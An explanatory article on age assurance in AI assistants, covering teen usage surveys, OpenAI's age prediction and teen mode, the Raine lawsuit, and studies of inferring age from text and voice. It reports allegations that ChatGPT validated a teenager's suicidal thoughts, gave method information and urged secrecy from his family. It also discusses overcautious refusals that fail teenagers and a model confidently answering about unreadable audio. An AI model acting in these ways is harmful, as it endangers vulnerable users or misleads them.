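# Age assurance and age-specific behaviour in general-purpose AI assistants

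## Why assistants need to know whether a user is a child

A general-purpose AI assistant is a chatbot that will attempt almost any task a user describes, such as working through a chemistry problem, drafting a letter, summarising a book or writing a program. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and others include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI. Adults, teenagers and younger children all use these products, but the companies that make them rarely know which age group a user belongs to.

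Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age band, from asking for a birthday to checking an identity document. Sellers of alcohol need it only to decide whether to serve a customer. The maker of an assistant may also want to let a 15-year-old in and have the assistant answer them differently from an adult. OpenAI set out this plan in a company post, *Building towards age prediction* (2025), which held that ChatGPT should not answer teenagers and adults in the same way.

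### Assistants and companions

Much of the public worry about children and chatbots began with companion chatbots, which companies build for the relationship itself. On Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022, users create characters with their own personalities and publish them for other people to talk to. Many of the characters imitate celebrities or fictional figures. People use companion chatbots for the conversation and may have no task to finish, whereas they mostly open an assistant to get something done.

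A user can move quickly from schoolwork to personal problems without switching products, asking about geometry in the afternoon and loneliness at midnight. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing group within the US non-profit Common Sense Media, reported in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* of October 2026 that ChatGPT still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person.

Makers of general-purpose assistants have more reason than makers of companion products to find out whether a user is a minor (under 18) and adapt the product's behaviour, rather than shut minors out. A minor who is shut out of an assistant loses help with subjects such as chemistry as well as a companion.

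### How many children use them, and for what

The most recent broad figures come from the United States. For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 between 18 and 26 March 2026. Two-thirds of them (67%) had used an AI chatbot. Asked which AI they used most, 40% named ChatGPT and 24% named one of Google's tools. Use rises with age, but it starts early:

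| | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has used an AI chatbot (all children) | 58% | 71% | 77% |
| Uses AI for schoolwork (AI users only) | 74% | 91% | 94% |
| Uses AI for schoolwork every day (AI users only) | 12% | 24% | 30% |
| Has used AI for information or advice on health or body (AI users only) | 42% | 60% | 75% |

The last three rows need careful reading because "AI" in those questions covered everything from ChatGPT to the summaries above search results. Fun was the most common use (89% of the children who used AI in this broad sense), followed by schoolwork (85%). Close to half had asked for advice on decisions about their future, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems. Among the chatbot users, 17% said a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of that group told a trusted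 adult.

An older survey found less personal use of chatbots. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 from 25 September to 9 October 2025, and ETCentric's *Pew Research* gives the sample size as 1,458. About 64% used chatbots, and about 30% did so daily. The most common uses were finding information (57%), schoolwork (54%) and entertainment (47%). Only 16% had used one for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice.

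Pew's 12% and Common Sense Media's 37% differ partly because Common Sense Media counted only children who use AI. Across its whole sample, the share is about 32%. Wording probably explains much of the remaining gap, because a child can discuss a personal problem with a chatbot without thinking of it as emotional support. Neither figure is specific to assistants, since Pew's examples of chatbots included Character.AI and Common Sense Media asked about every kind of AI tool. Both surveys suggest that a minority of children use AI for emotional support or personal problems, that this minority is still a large number of children, and that most children use these products for other reasons.

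The growth in teenagers' use of AI is easiest to see in schoolwork. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reports that 26% of US teenagers told Pew in 2024 that they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. A year later, the figure was 54%, but it covered all chatbots. The two figures are therefore not quite comparable, though use almost certainly rose. By August 2026, the figure was 70% for AI of any kind, according to the survey behind Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026).

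### Four ways to learn someone's age

Self-declaration means that users state their age or date of birth, for example on a sign-up form, and no one verifies it. This costs almost nothing to run and reveals very little about the user, but it fails whenever the user has a reason to lie.

Age inference estimates a user's age indirectly, from behaviour, account data or conversation. These estimates are sometimes wrong. For example, complaining about tomorrow's maths test suggests that a user is a pupil, but the user could be a teacher. OpenAI calls its own inference system age prediction.

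Age estimation means judging someone's age from a physical trait, usually the face and sometimes the voice. A shop assistant does this when a customer buys beer. The result is a guess with a margin of error, which matters most for customers close to the legal age.

Age verification checks a user's age against an authoritative record, such as a driving licence or a digital credential derived from an official document. When a shop assistant is unsure of a customer's age and asks for a driving licence, the date of birth on it establishes the customer's age, provided the card is real and belongs to the person holding it. Verification is the most reliable of the four methods, but it usually requires the most personal information. Some credentials are designed to reveal only that the holder is over a given age.

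A service can combine these methods, as the shop does: look first, and ask for the card only in doubtful cases.

### Thirteen, sixteen and eighteen

The age a service needs to establish depends on what it is deciding. The usual minimum for holding an account is 13. This comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a 1998 US law that required online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Many services found it simpler to bar those children. OpenAI set 13 as the minimum age for a teenager's account that a parent can link to their own.

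Newer laws, mostly about social media and data, have introduced 16 as a threshold. In December 2025, Australia was about to start enforcing a social media ban for under-16s (Silberling, 2025, *Three in ten U.S. teens use AI chatbots every day*). The European Union's 2016 data protection regulation also set 16 as the default age for consenting to data processing without a parent, but let member countries lower it to 13.

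Eighteen is the age of legal adulthood in most countries and the most important age threshold for an assistant's answers. In 2025, OpenAI planned to separate users under 18 from adults and block graphic sexual content for the younger group.

A system that checks only whether a user is under 18 puts an 11-year-old and a 17-year-old in the same group, even though the 11-year-old is too young for products such as the teenage version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI built for ages 13 to 17. Among 9- to 12-year-olds, who are all below that age range, 58% have used a chatbot.

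### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. Their lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project had earlier helped bring the first suits against Character.AI, according to their press release *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). The Raine case concerned an assistant that Adam had started using for homework.

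The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant within a few months. They allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods, urged him to keep his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They blame design choices in GPT-4o, the model he used, including its memory for personal details and its tendency to affirm whatever a user expressed.

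OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. Its lawyers called the death a tragedy but wrote that it was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). They said the chatbot had directed the teenager to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted selectively from chats that needed more context.

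Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide* reports that OpenAI, in its defence, pointed out that its terms barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, found it amazing that the company would accuse Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. A rule about under-18s does little if the company can't reliably tell who is under 18. Adam's conversations arguably contained evidence of his age. By his parents' account, he had asked ChatGPT about geometry homework, university admissions and California's restrictions on teenage drivers. Few adults would ask about all three over a couple of months, though an adult could ask about any one of them.

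The Raines want damages and a court order with eight parts. Four concern age: mandatory age verification for ChatGPT users, parental consent and controls for minors, reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, and an end to marketing to minors without safety disclosures. The other four, including a requirement that ChatGPT refuse requests for self-harm methods in a way no user can get around, would protect adults as much as minors.

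The allegations remain unproven. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California court order, lists the Raine suit in a coordinated proceeding. That proceeding had grown to 33 cases by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would make it subject to strict liability for defects, or a service, as OpenAI argues.

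### From the birthday box to active checks

On 16 September 2025, three weeks after the Raines filed suit and before any court had ordered it to act, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to tell users over 18 from users under 18. If the system was unsure, the user would get the under-18 experience, which adults could leave by proving their age. Parental controls followed that month, and in January 2026 the company said it would place young users in the under-18 experience automatically. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which is not a separate app or model. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers.

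Self-declaration is still used, and some users are never asked for their birthday because ChatGPT also works without an account. Legal pressure has kept growing. State legislatures have begun to write rules for chatbots, and in October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. They claim, among other things, that the company collected children's data without taking proper steps to find out whether its users were children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

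### Signal, decision, changed behaviour, result

Four steps have to happen before a child who opens an assistant is any safer. One example is a 15-year-old who signed up with a false birth date that made them an adult.

An assistant first needs a signal, meaning some evidence of the user's age. This could be a mention of tenth-grade biology or a birthday the user entered, though a false birthday is misleading. A face scan or a passport would be stronger evidence.

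The company, or more often its software, then weighs the signals and decides whether to treat the user as an adult or a minor. It can mistakenly treat a minor as an adult (a "missed minor") or an adult as a minor (a "misplaced adult"). Reducing one error tends to increase the other unless the signals improve. The system can also fail to act on a signal. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers registered accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version over many days of testing.

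If a user is judged to be a minor, the assistant's behaviour should change. The account goes into a teen mode, the set of model rules, filters and features for someone aged 13 to 17. Some changes are model-level safeguards, such as declining romantic roleplay, which the maker trains into the model or writes into its instructions. Others are system-level safeguards, which work outside the model, such as alerting a parent or blocking night-time use.

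The last part is the result, both in the assistant's answers and in the young person's life. The answers are fairly easy to test by sending the same prompts from adult and teenage accounts. The effect on the young person's life is much harder to test. After a refusal, a 15-year-old may talk to a parent or may ask a different chatbot, and the company usually won't find out which.

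## Reasons for and against treating minors differently

A teen mode makes sense only if an answer that suits an adult can be wrong for a 15-year-old. Few people dispute this for explicit sexual roleplay. It is less obvious for most of what teenagers ask an assistant, including questions about drinking, contraception or a fight with a parent. Overcautious answers to these questions can also do harm.

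### Impulse control and peer influence

The best-established differences between teenagers and adults come from research that was not about chatbots. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) summarises this research in a review of how AI that talks like a person might affect people aged 13 to 18. The brain systems that respond to reward and emotion tend to mature before the prefrontal systems, which support impulse control and long-term planning. Teenagers can reason well in a calm setting but seem more prone to take risks when emotions run high, a reward is immediate or other people are reacting to them. The studies the review cites on risk-taking date from 2005 and 2008, well before ChatGPT.

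It isn't clear how much of this finding applies to AI assistants. A teenager who looks up the effects of a drug on a quiet afternoon, usually with no friends watching, is in something like the calm setting, but one who asks at a party or after a break-up is not. The finding is therefore a better reason for care in heated conversations than for withholding facts.

Teenagers also learn social skills from disagreement, embarrassment and rejection. Neugnot-Cerioli worries that a chatbot that is always available and usually agrees will spare them too much of this. The mechanism is plausible, but she bases it on developmental studies and consultations with experts, and notes that research on chatbots' effects is still limited. Teenagers' sensitivity to feedback could also help them. For example, a shy 14-year-old might rehearse a difficult conversation with an assistant and then have it in real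 life.

### Trust in a chatbot that sounds caring

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) provides more direct experimental evidence. In the experiment, 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, read two short conversations between a student and a chatbot. In both, classmates had ignored the student's ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encouraged the student to talk to them about it. One chatbot used a "relational" style and told the student "I care, and I'm always here to listen". The other gave similar advice in a "transparent" style and reminded the student that AI has no feelings.

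On five-point scales, the children rated the relational chatbot as more human-like (4.03 against 3.30), emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83) and more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64). The gap in trust was small, less than a third of a standard deviation. The paper's summary describes the two styles as similarly helpful, but the average helpfulness ratings were 4.29 against 3.88, a wider gap than for trust. Some children may have liked the relational conversation better and so rated it higher on everything.

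Children who preferred the relational style reported worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than the other children. This pattern is worrying, but the children only read the conversations, and liking a style does not mean depending on it. The experiment also does not show that children are easier to win over than adults, because the parents chose a style for their child and did not rate the chatbots for themselves.

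### Emotional dependence

The evidence on dependence does involve chatbots, but it is weaker. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, lists six studies of psychological and emotional dependence. Most of the findings about adolescents are correlations. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who had experienced more emotional abuse tended to be more anxious and more dependent on AI. The researchers collected their data at one point in time, so they can't tell what caused what. *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* reports mostly small effects.

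*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) sorted accounts of companion chatbots relevant to teenagers into 53 topics and found emotional support alongside attachment, dependence and disrupted schoolwork. Such an analysis can show that these experiences occur but not how common they are, and people who use an assistant for homework may differ greatly from those who seek out a companion.

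Adults describe dependence as well. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found emotional effects from general-purpose use among young adults, very few of whom used chatbots for companionship. It also found that existing questionnaires on AI dependence matched poorly with people's own reports of it, which is a problem for other studies that rely on them. None of this research establishes that a 16-year-old is more likely than a 25-year-old to become dependent on an assistant.

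### The American Psychological Association's position

The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for US psychologists, wants safeguards for adolescents without waiting for better evidence. In a June 2025 health advisory, quoted in Gallagher's *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (2025), the APA warned that adolescents may struggle to tell simulated empathy from human understanding and are likely to place heightened trust in AI characters, particularly those posing as friends. It also urged everyone involved to consider young people's safety early and avoid repeating the mistakes made with social media, according to the UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel in report calling for guardrails* (2025).

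The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* explains that a later APA advisory also covers general-purpose chatbots because people often use them for emotional support, whatever their intended purpose.

"May" and "likely" fairly describe the evidence, and the APA's case is essentially precautionary. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online at the London School of Economics, said in UNRIC's *Protecting children in the age of AI* that nobody yet knows whether companion AI is damaging children's mental health in ways that will show up in 10 or 20 years. But restrictions also call for precaution, since their long-term effects are just as unknown.

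### Rights to information and privacy

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) gives children rights to information, privacy and expression as well as protection. *General comment No. 25* (2021), by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty, explains how these rights apply online. The committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries before issuing it. The committee supports robust age verification for products that are illegal for children, such as gambling, but says content controls should restrict children's access to information only to keep harmful material from them. It also lists mandatory identity checks among the practices that may interfere arbitrarily with a child's privacy.

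General comments interpret the treaty but do not bind governments as the treaty does. The United States, where the makers of the best-known assistants are based, has never ratified the treaty, so the document is mainly a moral argument there.

Safeguards for minors can fail a 15-year-old who asks whether something a relative did to her counts as abuse. An assistant that classes her question as sexual content and refuses to answer does not protect her. If it alerts her parents, it may alert the abuser. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child warns that monitoring can stop a child from reaching a helpline, and that privacy can be vital when the danger comes from a parent. It also reports that adolescents especially wanted free, confidential sexual and mental health services.

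The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, objects to a Senate bill that would require minors to get parental permission to use chatbots. EFF points out that a 17-year-old doesn't need permission to borrow a library book or search Google, and argues that asking an assistant the same question shouldn't require it either.

No one seems to have measured what happens to teenagers after an assistant refuses a question about sex, abuse or health. Harm is plausible, but the evidence for it is at least as weak as the evidence on dependence. The argument is also mainly an objection to a teen mode that refuses such questions. A mode that answered the 15-year-old frankly, told her it wasn't her fault and gave her a confidential helpline would respect her rights better than many adult versions do.

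### Differences within an age group, and the cost to adults

Children's competence develops unevenly, so a 14-year-old may handle medical information well but flattery badly. Livingstone, Nair and colleagues argue in *Children's Rights and Online Age Assurance Systems* (2024) that policy should suit different ages between birth and 18. A single mode for everyone aged 13 to 17 can't do that. Societies nevertheless accept crude age limits for driving and alcohol, partly because judging each person's maturity would be expensive and intrusive. An assistant that tried to estimate maturity would need to know far more about a teenager than one that only estimated age.

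These rules also burden adults, because a company can't identify minors without assessing everyone's age. Some adults have no government ID to prove their age, and others value anonymity. The harm to an adult wrongly placed in teen mode depends on how much that mode differs from the adult version. If it only makes the assistant act less like a friend, the mistake barely matters, but an adult who can't get frank advice about sex or drugs has a legitimate complaint.

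### Three alternatives

A company could build one model that is safe enough for everyone. It would not need to know users' ages, and children who lied about their age would be just as well protected. In the University of Oxford's *Social media and AI chatbot limits for children* (2026), psychiatry researchers call age limits alone a limited safeguard and put more weight on how companies design their systems. Many proposed protections for minors would suit adults just as well, such as the ban on encouraging suicide that OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) includes among its minimum rules for under-18s. The approach fails when adults reasonably want something unsuitable for a 14-year-old, such as help with an explicit novel, because a single model must either refuse the adult or write the same material for the child.

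Protection could instead depend on signs of distress at any age. This would help a middle-aged man in crisis and a 15-year-old whose account has an adult's birth date. Kim and colleagues found that the children most drawn to a caring chatbot had more stress and poorer relationships, which suggests that age alone is a poor guide to vulnerability. But this approach would miss a cheerful 14-year-old who wants sexual roleplay, and a user could grow dependent over months without showing distress. The software would also have to scan conversations for signs of a user's emotional state. The UN committee wants governments to prohibit emotional inference that manipulates children. Detecting a crisis has a much better purpose, but it needs the same intimate data.

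Excluding minors would prevent direct harm to the children it kept out, but they would lose health information, late-night support and help with schoolwork. Ambrose (2026) writes in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that a ban would require age checks for everyone and that children often get around such bans. Children who got around the ban would probably end up using the adult version. Livingstone and colleagues argue that most minimum ages set by online services reflect a business decision to avoid designing for children, which becomes cynical when the company enforces the limit badly and still profits from the children who get in.

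The case for exclusion is stronger for very young children, who have less to gain from an assistant. In guidance quoted by UNRIC, the British government tells parents not to let under-fives use AI tools or chatbots until more is known.

### A question about alcohol

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "How much can I safely drink on Saturday?" The table assumes the system has the user's age whenever a policy depends on it.

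| Policy | 14-year-old | 17-year-old | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teen mode for under-18s | Advice not to drink, an explanation that adult limits don't apply, and the signs of alcohol poisoning | The same answer | Adult guidance, with exceptions such as pregnancy and medication |
| One model for everyone | Adult guidance, plus a warning that it doesn't apply to minors | The same answer | The same answer |
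| Protection triggered by distress | Adult guidance, unless the user seems to be in trouble | The same answer | The same answer |
| Excluding minors | No answer | No answer | Adult guidance, after an age check |

Teen mode gives the 14-year-old the best answer here. The 17-year-old may already have decided to drink and could also use practical advice, such as eating first and never leaving an unconscious friend alone. Teen mode could include that advice. OpenAI's blueprint wouldn't rule it out, because it calls for chatbots not to help minors obtain dangerous or illegal substances, and answering a question about drinking limits doesn't help them obtain alcohol.

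Eighteen is an odd dividing line for this question anyway. A 17-year-old can legally buy beer in Germany, while a 20-year-old American can't.

A single model for users of all ages does nearly as well as a teen mode, because an answer about alcohol, for example, can state whom it applies to. The main weakness is that a 14-year-old may remember the number in the answer and ignore the warning. Adding a warning works for much health information but fails for sexual roleplay, because the content stays the same.

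A system that waits for signs of distress before adjusting its answers gives a calm 14-year-old the same limits as an adult. It works better if a user writes "I've had ten drinks and I can't stand up", because someone of any age in that state needs to hear about emergency help straight away. Excluding minors leaves both the calm teenager and the drunk one to ask a friend, use a search engine or lie about their age.

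### Where the main parties disagree

OpenAI puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict, and its blueprint would have every provider follow ChatGPT in defaulting to protective settings when a user's age is uncertain. The best objection to this ranking is that privacy is sometimes part of safety. A system that shares more with parents in the name of safety could endanger a teenager whose parent is violent.

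Common Sense Media supports separate treatment but doubts that OpenAI's current version works. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, call distinct experiences for minors the right direction. They want to know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age, and how often its alerts to parents fail. They also say parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't use them. A defender of parental controls could answer that parents know their own child's maturity, whereas a company's default is the same for millions of teenagers.

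That is roughly the view of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. In its report, Ambrose opposes universal age checks, content restrictions and bans. She prefers a "child flag", an optional setting that parents would turn on once per device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag, and other users would not have to prove their age. The flag would not protect children whose parents never turn it on. Livingstone and colleagues expect unequal results from any policy that relies on parents to manage children's digital lives, because parents differ so much in time, money and expertise.

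Livingstone and colleagues would accept age assurance in a service designed around children's rights, with children consulted on the design and a formal assessment of how it affects them. They object to using it simply to keep children out. In *Why the age debate in Europe is asking the wrong question*, the campaign group 5Rights Foundation similarly wants services to use age assurance to give children a different experience, suited to their stage of development.

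This position is difficult to put into practice now. Livingstone and colleagues themselves cite a European review which concluded that no current method of age assurance adequately protects people's fundamental rights. Until one does, a company that wants to treat children differently has to use a flawed method or design its product for all ages at once.

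## Inferring age from conversation, account activity and voice

Age inference requires no action from the user and can in principle detect a false birth date, but it involves examining every user's data. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, and most of them are presumably adults.

### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user stated. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI doesn't explain in either document how much each signal counts or what data it used to train the model.

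Each of these signals is weak evidence of age on its own, and it takes time to collect enough of them to combine. An account that is inactive during school hours could belong to a nurse on day shifts. If the account is also three weeks old and has asked many questions about quadratic equations and a school play, a teenager is the more likely owner.

ChatGPT puts users who give an age between 13 and 17 directly into teen mode, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Age prediction therefore matters mainly for accounts with an adult birthday or none. The model estimates whether the user is probably under 18, and that estimate can override the stated birthday. OpenAI's stated policy is still to default to teen mode when the user's age is in doubt.

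ChatGPT may treat an account as an adult's for months and then switch it to teen mode because the model has made a new prediction. The user receives an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age, but can ignore both and keep using the account in teen mode. An adult who wants the full version back can send a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or older, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that account's age.

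In January, OpenAI said that people wrongly placed in the under-18 version would always have a fast, simple way to restore full access, but it now says that the availability of age verification varies by account. If a new prediction moves adults out of the adult version, they can verify their age at any time, but others have to check whether the option appears in their settings. A fault in the mobile apps has also shown the option to people who can't use it.

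### Known errors

OpenAI gives no error rate in its January announcement, help page or August launch post. The figure in circulation comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, recounted in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, that the system was at one point mistaking minors for adults about 12% of the time. Engadget puts ChatGPT's weekly teenage users at around 100 million, so that rate would have meant roughly 12 million missed minors. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

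Even if the 12% figure still holds, it says nothing about the share of adults the system misplaces, and OpenAI hasn't published that either.

ChatGPT's age detection wrongly places some adults in teen mode. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this happened to "more than a few" adult subscribers. It suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about teenage topics make the mistake more likely. The suggestion fits OpenAI's list of signals, but it is a guess. Complaints also can't show how common the mistake is, because adults whom the system classifies correctly have no reason to post about it.

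The best-documented misses come from the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, in which ChatGPT acknowledged that testers were 13 but left their accounts in the adult version. Over a week, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts that suggested the user was a young teenager, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*).

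This failure has a plausible technical explanation. The language model that writes a reply works from the words of the current conversation, while age prediction labels the whole account using signals that accumulate over time. OpenAI doesn't say that a statement in a chat changes the label. Some caution is reasonable, since a person who types "I'm 13" may be a novelist trying out a character or a parent asking on a child's behalf. But the testers said it several times, on top of a week of other evidence, and OpenAI's own policy is to choose the safer version when in doubt. The system prompts an adult it switches by mistake to verify their age, but it offers no similar correction to a 13-year-old it leaves in the adult version.

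The test doesn't show how often the system misses real teenagers, because adults pretending to be teenagers may not reproduce a real teenager's login times and habits, and the system might have switched the accounts in the third week. Fowler replies that seven days is already a long time for a child to go without the protections.

### Reading age from text

OpenAI hasn't explained how it infers a user's age from topics. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, describes one way to do this in detail. Its system uses only the conversation, with no account data, and applies a fixed procedure around an unmodified language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

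The procedure first decides whether to infer age. The researchers didn't want a mention of exams or an unhappy message to trigger a check by itself, because the system would then profile people needlessly. A check should run only when someone's likely age, school stage or risk as a minor is at issue, though several weak signs that agree can justify one. They tested this decision separately on invented requests. The final version started a check in 86% of the cases that called for one, and 82% of the checks it started were justified. It therefore skipped about one necessary check in seven, and the rest of the system can't identify a minor whose check was skipped.

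Once a check begins, the system has to tie each piece of evidence to the person typing. "My daughter has a maths test tomorrow" is about school but suggests an adult. The system therefore discounts remarks about other people, memories of school, quoted text and the chatbot's own guesses. It gives most weight to strong evidence, such as a school assignment the user has to complete or a settled adult responsibility. Weaker signs, such as family conflict or writing style, count only if several agree and nothing stronger contradicts them. The system must also cite the words in the conversation that support each piece of direct evidence.

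If there is too little evidence, the system classes the user as not a minor, whereas OpenAI's stated default is to treat the user as a minor. Zhang and colleagues chose their default for a test that allowed only two answers, and they note that a real service could ask the user or be more cautious.

Their benchmark has 8,328 Chinese dialogues, including 1,665 reserved for the final test. Half of the speakers in the test were minors, and none stated an age or school year. The system's precision (the share of flagged speakers who really were minors) was 0.936, and its recall (the share of minors it flagged) was 0.904. It found about 753 of the 833 minors and wrongly flagged about 52 of the 832 adults. Asking the same Gemini model directly found nearly as many minors but wrongly flagged roughly 150 adults, so the main benefit of the extra procedure was that it wrongly flagged fewer adults. The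 precision figure depends on half of the speakers being minors, which is unlikely among users of a general-purpose assistant.

The researchers also asked 50 adults aged 20 to 30 to read 40 of the test dialogues, a selection weighted towards difficult ones. The readers were right 72.6% of the time on average. The system scored 60%, 77.5% and 65% in three runs on the same dialogues, so it did worse than the average reader in two of them. Its 92% accuracy on the full test can't be compared directly with the readers' score, because the full test had a smaller share of difficult dialogues. On the five dialogues that the researchers classed as borderline, the readers were right 54.8% of the time, little better than chance, and some conversations probably don't contain enough information for anyone to judge age.

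A bigger limitation is that all the dialogues are synthetic, so the labels are not based on real users' ages. The researchers generated about half of the dialogues from anonymised posts by people seeking psychological help, and the rest from the topics of school textbooks and adult courses. In the latter group, a speaker counts as a minor if the dialogue was based on a school textbook. A high score may partly reflect a language model's ability to find hints that the generating process introduced.

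Real conversations are messier than the test data. A teenager may ask for a film recommendation and leave, or may be hiding their age on purpose. A parent may work through the same school textbook with a child, whereas the adults in the textbook half of the data were studying for university courses or professional exams. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how the system would perform on a real platform, and they advise against using its output alone to trigger high-stakes automatic actions. That advice arguably still allows an automatic switch to teen mode if there is a working appeal, but it rules out contacting the police on that basis, which OpenAI said in 2025 it might do in rare cases when a minor was in acute distress.

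### Judging age from a voice

Young children tend to talk to AI rather than type. When they do, a system can infer their age from their words, as it would from text, and estimate it from the sound of their voice. OpenAI's published age signals don't include voice.

In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose models that accept audio can judge a child's age. They used recordings of 28 American children aged 5 to 10 and another 250 aged roughly 8 to 11. For each clip, they asked the models whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was, asking each question three times. Every child was under 13, so every "yes" was a mistake. The table gives the share of usable answers that wrongly put a child over 13.

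| Recordings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Audio Preview | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 5–10, scripted speech, about 6 seconds | 3.6% | No result | 23.8% |
| Ages 5–10, spontaneous speech, about 6 seconds | 9.5% | No result | 39.5% |
| Ages 8–11, spontaneous speech, about 30 seconds | 11.6% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Ages 8–11, spontaneous speech, about 6 seconds | 15.5% | 42.5% | 29.7% |

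The best and worst results, 2.5% and 42.5%, came from the same OpenAI model listening to the same group of children. The main difference was clip length, although the model gave no usable answer for many of the short clips. The researchers considered anything above 5% too high for an effective age check. Counting further tests with background noise, only three of the 12 combinations of model and recording met that limit. The researchers chose the limit themselves because they found none in any regulation or earlier study, which also makes OpenAI's appeal to "industry standards" hard to assess.

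Gemini's age estimates from the voices tended to rise with the children's real ages, but on the scripted clips they were off by an average of 1.5 years. Guessing seven for every child would have given a smaller average error of 1.1 years.

Gemini and GPT-4o mostly judged children's ages less accurately from transcripts than from audio. Given transcripts of the 30-second recordings, each model judged the children to be over 13 more than half of the time. A ten-year-old explaining a science lesson may well seem older in writing than in speech. Cutting the transcripts to six seconds raised Gemini's average estimate for these children from 11.3 to 16.2 years. GPT-4o, however, made fewer over-13 mistakes with the six-second transcripts (about 12%) than with the six-second audio. Many voice products convert speech to text before the language model receives it, which discards the pitch and articulation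 that might have revealed that the speaker was a child.

Stewart and colleagues also had three technical failures, none of which produced a warning. In one, the software library that packaged the recordings for Gemini encoded each recording twice, so the model received an unreadable string of characters. Gemini mostly answered anyway, describing mature adult voices and estimating the younger group's average age at 36.8, when it was actually 7.4. With a newer version of the library, its estimate for one 7-year-old fell from 48 to 7. The team had spent months testing other explanations, such as background noise.

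OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview in the middle of the study and replaced it with gpt-audio, which refused nearly every question about age and never gave a number. If a company had tested its age check on the old model, those results would not have applied to the new one.

The models also gave contradictory answers, placing the same clip both under 13 and over 18 in 3.2% of paired answers. Nvidia's Nemotron judged the speaker to be over 13 in 39.5% of the younger children's spontaneous clips, but when asked for a number it gave an age over 13 in only 8.9%. Asking both questions was a useful safeguard. When the researchers counted a child as 13 or over only if both answers agreed, the error rate fell below 3% in ten of the 12 combinations.

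The study's recordings include no adults, so it measures how often a model mistakes children for adults but not how often it mistakes adults for children. A model that called every speaker a child would have scored perfectly. The recordings also include no teenagers, although telling a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old is probably the harder task for an assistant with an age threshold of 18. The study didn't test any system built specifically to judge age from speech, and such a system might do much better.

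### Missing history and mixed signals

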